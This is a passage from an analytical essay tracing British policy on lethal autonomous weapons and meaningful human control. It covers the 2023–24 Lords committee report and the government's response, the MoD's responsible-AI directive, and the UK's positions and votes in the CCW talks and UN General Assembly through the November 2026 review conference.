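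The peers accepted that it would be hard to set a single minimum level of human control, because the level needed depends on how complex and transparent the system is, how well its operator is trained, and when, where and for how long it is used. They still asked the government to embed human control at every stage of a weapon's life, "particularly" in selecting and attacking targets. They said operators should understand their weapons well enough to override them where necessary. The committee also wanted the ministry to show Parliament that its legal reviews could handle weapons that keep learning after deployment, and to set thresholds for reviewing them again.

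### The government's reply and the April debate

The government published its response on 21 February 2024 and accepted most of this. It committed to "meaningful human control", the phrase Astor had still been trying to define, and said it would achieve this through context-appropriate human involvement. It explained that the amount of involvement would vary because, for instance, an engagement at sea might justify more autonomy than one in a crowded city. It divided human involvement into work done before use, such as testing and training; during use, such as setting parameters and monitoring; and after use, such as investigations.

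An investigation after an attack may establish who was responsible, but it cannot control the attack. By counting investigations as human involvement, the government conflated accountability with control, even though a commander can be fully accountable for a strike that nobody supervised. Its critics treat the two separately.

The government's only reservation about the training the peers wanted was that operators need not know as much as a software engineer. It said that a new legal review "would be appropriate" after a material change to a weapon that learns, but it set no threshold. Its only promise that did not depend on context was that nuclear weapons would be under human *political* control "at all times", however it used AI.

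Drone Wars UK's *Proceed in Harmony* (2024) noted that the government had enthusiastically claimed the committee's cautious approach as its own. Critics quoted in Computer Weekly's *Government insists it is acting responsibly on military AI* thought ministers had merely confirmed a policy they had already chosen.

The Lords debated the report on 19 April 2024. Lisvane gave the government's response "two cheers", welcoming the commitment to meaningful control but seeing no effort to show how Parliament would hold ministers to it (Parallel Parliament, 2024). Another peer wanted new international law and understood the government to have promised human control at all stages of a weapon's life (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate*, 2024).

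Other speakers worried about too much caution. Lord Hamilton had feared that his own committee would be Luddite, and was relieved that it was not. Lord Houghton, who declared advisory roles with Thales and two other companies, asked the minister not to let "undue caution" hold back progress. He said the committee had come to understand that humans would "nearly always" decide on lethal force where an ethical or legal constraint applied. Viscount Waverley thought that proceeding with caution was "for an ideal world", as Parallel Parliament records. Houghton's "nearly always" was much weaker than the "always—always" with which Astor had reassured the same House in 2013.

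Replying for the government, the Earl of Minto said that the ministry would always have "context-appropriate human involvement and, therefore, meaningful human control, responsibility and accountability", according to Computer Weekly. Most of the disagreement is about whether context-appropriate involvement amounts to meaningful control. The government holds that it does if qualified people have judged the involvement sufficient for the weapon and its surroundings, and that requiring the same supervision of every weapon would leave a ship defenceless. Critics reply that the government has replaced a demanding word with a vague one, and that the people who want to use a weapon will also judge what is sufficient.

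The government is right about the ship, but few of its critics dispute that case. Hamilton recalled that the Stop Killer Robots witnesses, when asked about Phalanx, told the committee that their objections did not apply to it. The harder cases are weapons that search for vehicles or people on land. The government said that operations in a city would call for less autonomy than operations at sea, but it set no minimum level of human control for either. Until it does, the critics are right that the standard allows more autonomy than the wording of 2013 or January 2021 did, even if British forces never use the extra freedom.

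### Rules for applying the promise

The government had told the peers that detailed rules were coming. The Ministry of Defence set them out in a directive, *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, which builds on the 2022 strategy and policy. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, this version dates from 13 November 2024 and its standard is "appropriate human oversight". "Oversight" usually suggests that someone is watching, which the 2022 policy did not always require, but "appropriate" leaves the same room for judgement as before.

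The directive did add officials to oversee compliance with the ethical principles. By 2025 each major organisation in the ministry had appointed a senior officer for responsible AI, according to the UK Defence Journal, which linked the work to that year's Strategic Defence Review. A team developing a weapon now answers to someone outside the team. The officers' first joint report, the Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), assesses the ministry's "organisational maturity" in applying its responsible AI practices, meaning how well it follows its own procedures. A weapon could pass all of those procedures and still attack without anyone monitoring it.

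## Whether the government wanted new international law

Ministers can withdraw a promise about human control at any time, whereas a treaty would be harder to leave and would bind every state that joined. In April 2015, as states met in Geneva, the Foreign Office told the Guardian that "at present, we do not see the need for a prohibition" on lethal autonomous weapons, because international humanitarian law already regulated them sufficiently. Burt had given Parliament a similar reason for refusing a moratorium in 2013, and officials were still giving it in 2024.

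### The case that existing law is enough

The UK Government set out its legal argument most fully in its 2024 submission to the UN, where it wrote that there was "no gap in the application of IHL" (international humanitarian law) to autonomy in weapons. The argument starts from the premise that IHL covers every weapon, whatever its technology, and that no state is exempt. Hardly anyone disputes this. The UN General Assembly resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), which many supporters of a treaty welcomed, also affirms it.

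Critics dispute how much the general rules settle. International humanitarian law forbids an attack that would probably cause excessive civilian harm, but it does not specify how long a drone may keep searching after a person last looked at the area. In September 2026 Austria asked for "legal clarity" on such matters and warned against "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations", according to a transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

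The second premise is that Article 36 reviews should stop an unlawful autonomous weapon from reaching a state's forces. Critics object that each state reviews its own weapons and can keep the results secret. In addition, the duty to review weapons comes from Additional Protocol I, which the United States, Israel and India have not joined, though the United States reviews its weapons under its own rules.

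The government also relied on Article 82 of the same protocol, which requires states to make legal advisers available to commanders. Their advice is useful for a planned strike but less useful for a drone that searches for an hour, because a lawyer can only advise on what the commander knows at launch, and the drone may find its target among people who arrived later.

The third premise is that states answer for unlawful attacks, commanders answer for their decisions, and nobody can transfer that accountability to a machine. Critics reply that a rule about who is accountable does not guarantee that a court could convict anyone. War crimes generally require some form of intent. A commander who deployed a well-tested weapon in good faith may have committed no crime if it killed a crowd of civilians, even though the state would still be responsible. Heyns had raised this problem in 2013, and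 the government did not explain in its submission how a prosecutor would overcome it.

Even if all three premises are true, they show only that the law applies to autonomous weapons, not that it is enough. Britain has not always thought general rules were enough. In a working paper for a CCW meeting, the United Kingdom (2025) described the treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions as "a crucial part of the humanitarian disarmament architecture" and promised to urge other states to join them. IHL already covered both weapons when states banned them. The government could answer that those bans followed years of civilian deaths, and that autonomous weapons have no equivalent record so far. But it also accepted the CCW's pre-emptive ban on blinding lasers.

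A better reason for caution is that a new treaty might weaken existing law. The government said it opposed any attempt to "dilute or derogate from" IHL, and states that negotiate a ban on some autonomous weapons might later argue that all the others were allowed. Drafters usually deal with this by adding a clause that preserves existing law. Neither such a clause nor the argument from IHL addresses the objection that it is wrong in itself for a machine to choose whom to kill.

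### Burt's "will not" and the claim of 2024

Burt told the Commons that lethal autonomous robots "will not" meet the requirements of IHL. Eleven years later the UK Government told the UN that autonomous systems could support "increased compliance" with IHL by improving the "evidence, analysis and timeliness of decision making". It said this might protect civilians better.

The two statements are mostly about different systems, although they look like a reversal. Burt meant weapons with no human control, and he had excluded any weapon whose parameters a person had set. The 2024 claim covers any system with autonomous functions, including those that people closely supervise. The government was still as opposed as Burt to weapons without appropriate human involvement, and said that no state should develop or deploy them.

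The government's attitude still changed. Burt said the law would bar these weapons, while officials in 2024 presented autonomy as a way to comply with it. The Ministry of Defence had held a similar view to the officials' since its 2011 doctrine note, so Burt may have been the exception. There is also little evidence for the later view. Most of the government's examples concern better information, which can help a person decide whether to attack, but they don't show that a weapon choosing its own target would obey the law more often. The government claimed only that autonomy had "potential", and cited no trial or operation.

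### Alternatives to a ban, 2019 to 2023

By 2019 the UK was arguing in Geneva that a ban would be "premature". This was milder than the Foreign Office's wording in 2015, because a ban that is premature now may be right later, although the Foreign Office had also qualified its position with "at present". The government did not say in either statement what would change its mind.

The CCW's review conference in December 2021 was the first serious chance to begin treaty negotiations. Many states wanted to begin them, but others, including Britain, thought existing law was sufficient. Because the CCW works by consensus, the conference only extended the experts' discussions.

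British diplomats proposed that the Group of Governmental Experts write an "authoritative statement" of how international humanitarian law (IHL) applies to these weapons, together with best practice. With the United States and several other allies, they also put forward "Draft Articles on Autonomous Weapon Systems". The articles were laid out like a treaty and contained prohibitions, but their sponsors drew these from existing IHL, so an army that already obeyed the law would not have had to give up anything.

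The UK Government still recommended both documents in 2024, and listed further work for the GGE on human involvement, human-machine teaming and technical standards. Such shared guidance would have some value, particularly for states with few military lawyers. But it would not address the critics' complaint unless it was specific about time, place and targets, and governments would be free to ignore it.

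In November 2023 the CCW's members, including Britain, gave the GGE a new mandate to draft the elements of an international instrument and agree on them by consensus, without specifying what kind of instrument it would be. An instrument can be a treaty or a political declaration, so states that wanted a ban and states that wanted guidelines could both agree to the wording. Two weeks later the Lords committee on AI in weapon systems said that binding and non-binding measures each had their advocates, and that the main thing was to speed up work towards an effective international instrument. In its reply, the government pointed to existing law and the Geneva talks, and described a treaty banning some of the weapons as a threat to British defence.

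### How Britain voted in New York

The UN General Assembly in New York decides by majority, so no single state can block a resolution there, but its resolutions on autonomous weapons are not binding. The roll call in the Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023) shows that Britain and the United States were among the 152 states that voted in favour on 22 December 2023. Russia, India, Belarus and Mali voted against, and 11 states abstained. The resolution led to the UN report for which Britain wrote its 2024 submission.

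Britain voted yes again on 2 December 2024, when the resolution passed by 166 votes to 3 with 15 abstentions, as the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) records. This vote was slightly more awkward for Britain because Poland, Romania, Ukraine and the three Baltic states, which had all supported the first resolution, now abstained. The new resolution also set up informal consultations in New York, outside the forum that Britain preferred. But the text was weaker than its supporters had wanted because "a small number of highly-militarised states" had insisted on changes, according to Stop Killer Robots.

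The 2025 resolution came closest to calling for a treaty. In it the UN General Assembly asked CCW members to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations", but only noted the Secretary-General's call for a legally binding one. It passed on 1 December by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the voting summary in the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). In October 2026, 163 states supported a further resolution, according to the title of Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Neither total shows how Britain voted. Britain's votes in 2023 and 2024 show that it was willing, unlike Russia, to join states that wanted a ban in calling the subject urgent. They do not show that it wanted a treaty, since the resolutions of those years did not require one.

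### A new government and the same answer

Labour won the general election of July 2024, and at first its leader, Keir Starmer, sounded different from the previous government. That September he told the UN General Assembly that armed forces were deploying AI "without agreed rules" and that "the UK will lead again", according to Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*. His remark about the lack of agreed rules was hard to reconcile with the view that existing law had no gap.

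A parliamentarian soon asked whether, in view of that speech, the government supported a treaty on autonomous weapons. Lord Coaker, now a defence minister, answered on 23 October. In opposition he had pressed Baroness Goldie for an unequivocal statement about human oversight, and she had not given a direct answer. He did not give one either. He described the GGE's mandate, noted that Britain had joined the consensus on it in 2023, and said that the government "remains committed to working constructively and proactively" to fulfil it, but did not say whether the instrument should be a treaty (UK Parliament).

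At the New York consultations in May 2025, Britain helped to lead a joint statement that called the CCW "the international community's best opportunity to make progress". Article 36 thought the real purpose was to stop states from discussing the weapons anywhere but Geneva. That is the group's inference, and the words it quotes are also consistent with a sincere preference for Geneva. Such a preference is defensible, because rules on autonomous weapons would do little good if Russia, China and the United States stayed outside them. The UK Government had told the UN that every country likely to build the weapons needed to negotiate the rules. The drawback is that any one of those countries can block an agreement.

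That September, Brazil read out a statement in the GGE on behalf of 42 states. It said that the chair's draft, known as the rolling text, was a "sufficient basis for negotiations" and that they were ready to begin negotiating within the CCW (Automated Decision Research quotes it at length). Britain did not join the statement, despite its commitment to the Geneva talks, but 16 NATO members did, including France, Germany, Italy and Norway.

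Neither of the government's usual reasons explains why it did not sign. The proposed talks would have been in its preferred forum, where the consensus rule would have let it block any result it disliked, and the statement did not specify a legally binding instrument. Article 36 called signing it "a very low level of ask" and blamed the "knee-jerk anxiety" of British officials, though it offered no evidence about what those officials thought. The United States, Canada and Poland did not sign either, but the 16 allies that did had evidently concluded that they could negotiate without endangering their defence.

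On 10 November 2025 an MP asked the Foreign Office whether it supported treaty negotiations in 2027. The minister Stephen Doughty replied three days later, again without saying yes or no. He praised the CCW as "inclusive, expert and consensus based" and said Britain wanted to encourage agreement on "appropriate norms and standards", according to UK Parliament. Norms and standards can exist without a treaty, so he leaned towards a non-binding outcome without committing to it.

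The CCW's annual meeting that month lasted only 31 minutes and skipped the general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*. British diplomats put their views in the working paper instead, and complained there that the meeting had dealt only with procedure. The United Kingdom called the rolling text the GGE's "best opportunity" to fulfil its mandate and wanted to use it as the basis for "further discussions and deliberations". The 42 states had called the same text a basis for negotiations. By late 2025 the government's disagreement with its European allies had narrowed to the word "negotiations", which would have committed Britain to bargaining over an agreement.

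### The talks of 2026

The GGE finished its work on 4 September 2026 after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The following week its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told delegates that the agreed elements included a requirement for human judgement and control, some detail on how people should exercise them, and measures to reduce risk and preserve accountability (United Nations). Britain had therefore accepted, at least as a basis for more work, that an international text should include something about human control that IHL does not state explicitly, though it could still regard the elements as an explanation of existing law.

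Austria was less pleased. Its delegate said that a few delegations, which the delegate did not name, had forced deletions and fundamental changes at the last minute. The GGE had also left the hardest decision, what kind of talks to hold next, to the review conference in November.

In the United Nations transcript, the British delegate "warmly welcomes" the report, looks forward to "a new mandate that builds on the results", and wants a way forward that can "command broad support" and allow progress within the CCW. The delegate does not say whether the mandate should be for negotiation. Austria and Russia are more explicit. Austria wants to negotiate a protocol and says that "another deliberative mandate" would solve nothing, while Russia wants the GGE to remain "a forum for discussions".

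Russia's legal reasoning in that debate was close to Britain's. Its delegate said that IHL applied fully, that the weapons could reduce harm, and that human control was important but each state should decide what form it took. Britain had made versions of all three points in 2024. But Russia saw no convincing case for any new restriction and had voted against the resolutions of 2023 and 2024, whereas Britain had voted for them and wanted agreed norms. Britain had also said that some autonomous weapons were unacceptable for everyone.

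The review conference ended on Saturday 21 November, a day later than planned. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations on a rulebook, but did not get them. States instead agreed to spend two more years on the subject and to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. Activists blamed Russia and the United States for the weaker wording. Britain did not sponsor the proposal, but it also did not use the power every member had to block the outcome.

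A British government could take a full part in the next two years of talks on these terms without supporting a treaty, and could still insist at the end that existing law is enough. The states may fail to agree on a text by 2028. If they do agree, they could issue it as a political declaration or as guidelines, which would create no new legal duties. A protocol to the CCW would bind only the states that later consented to it.
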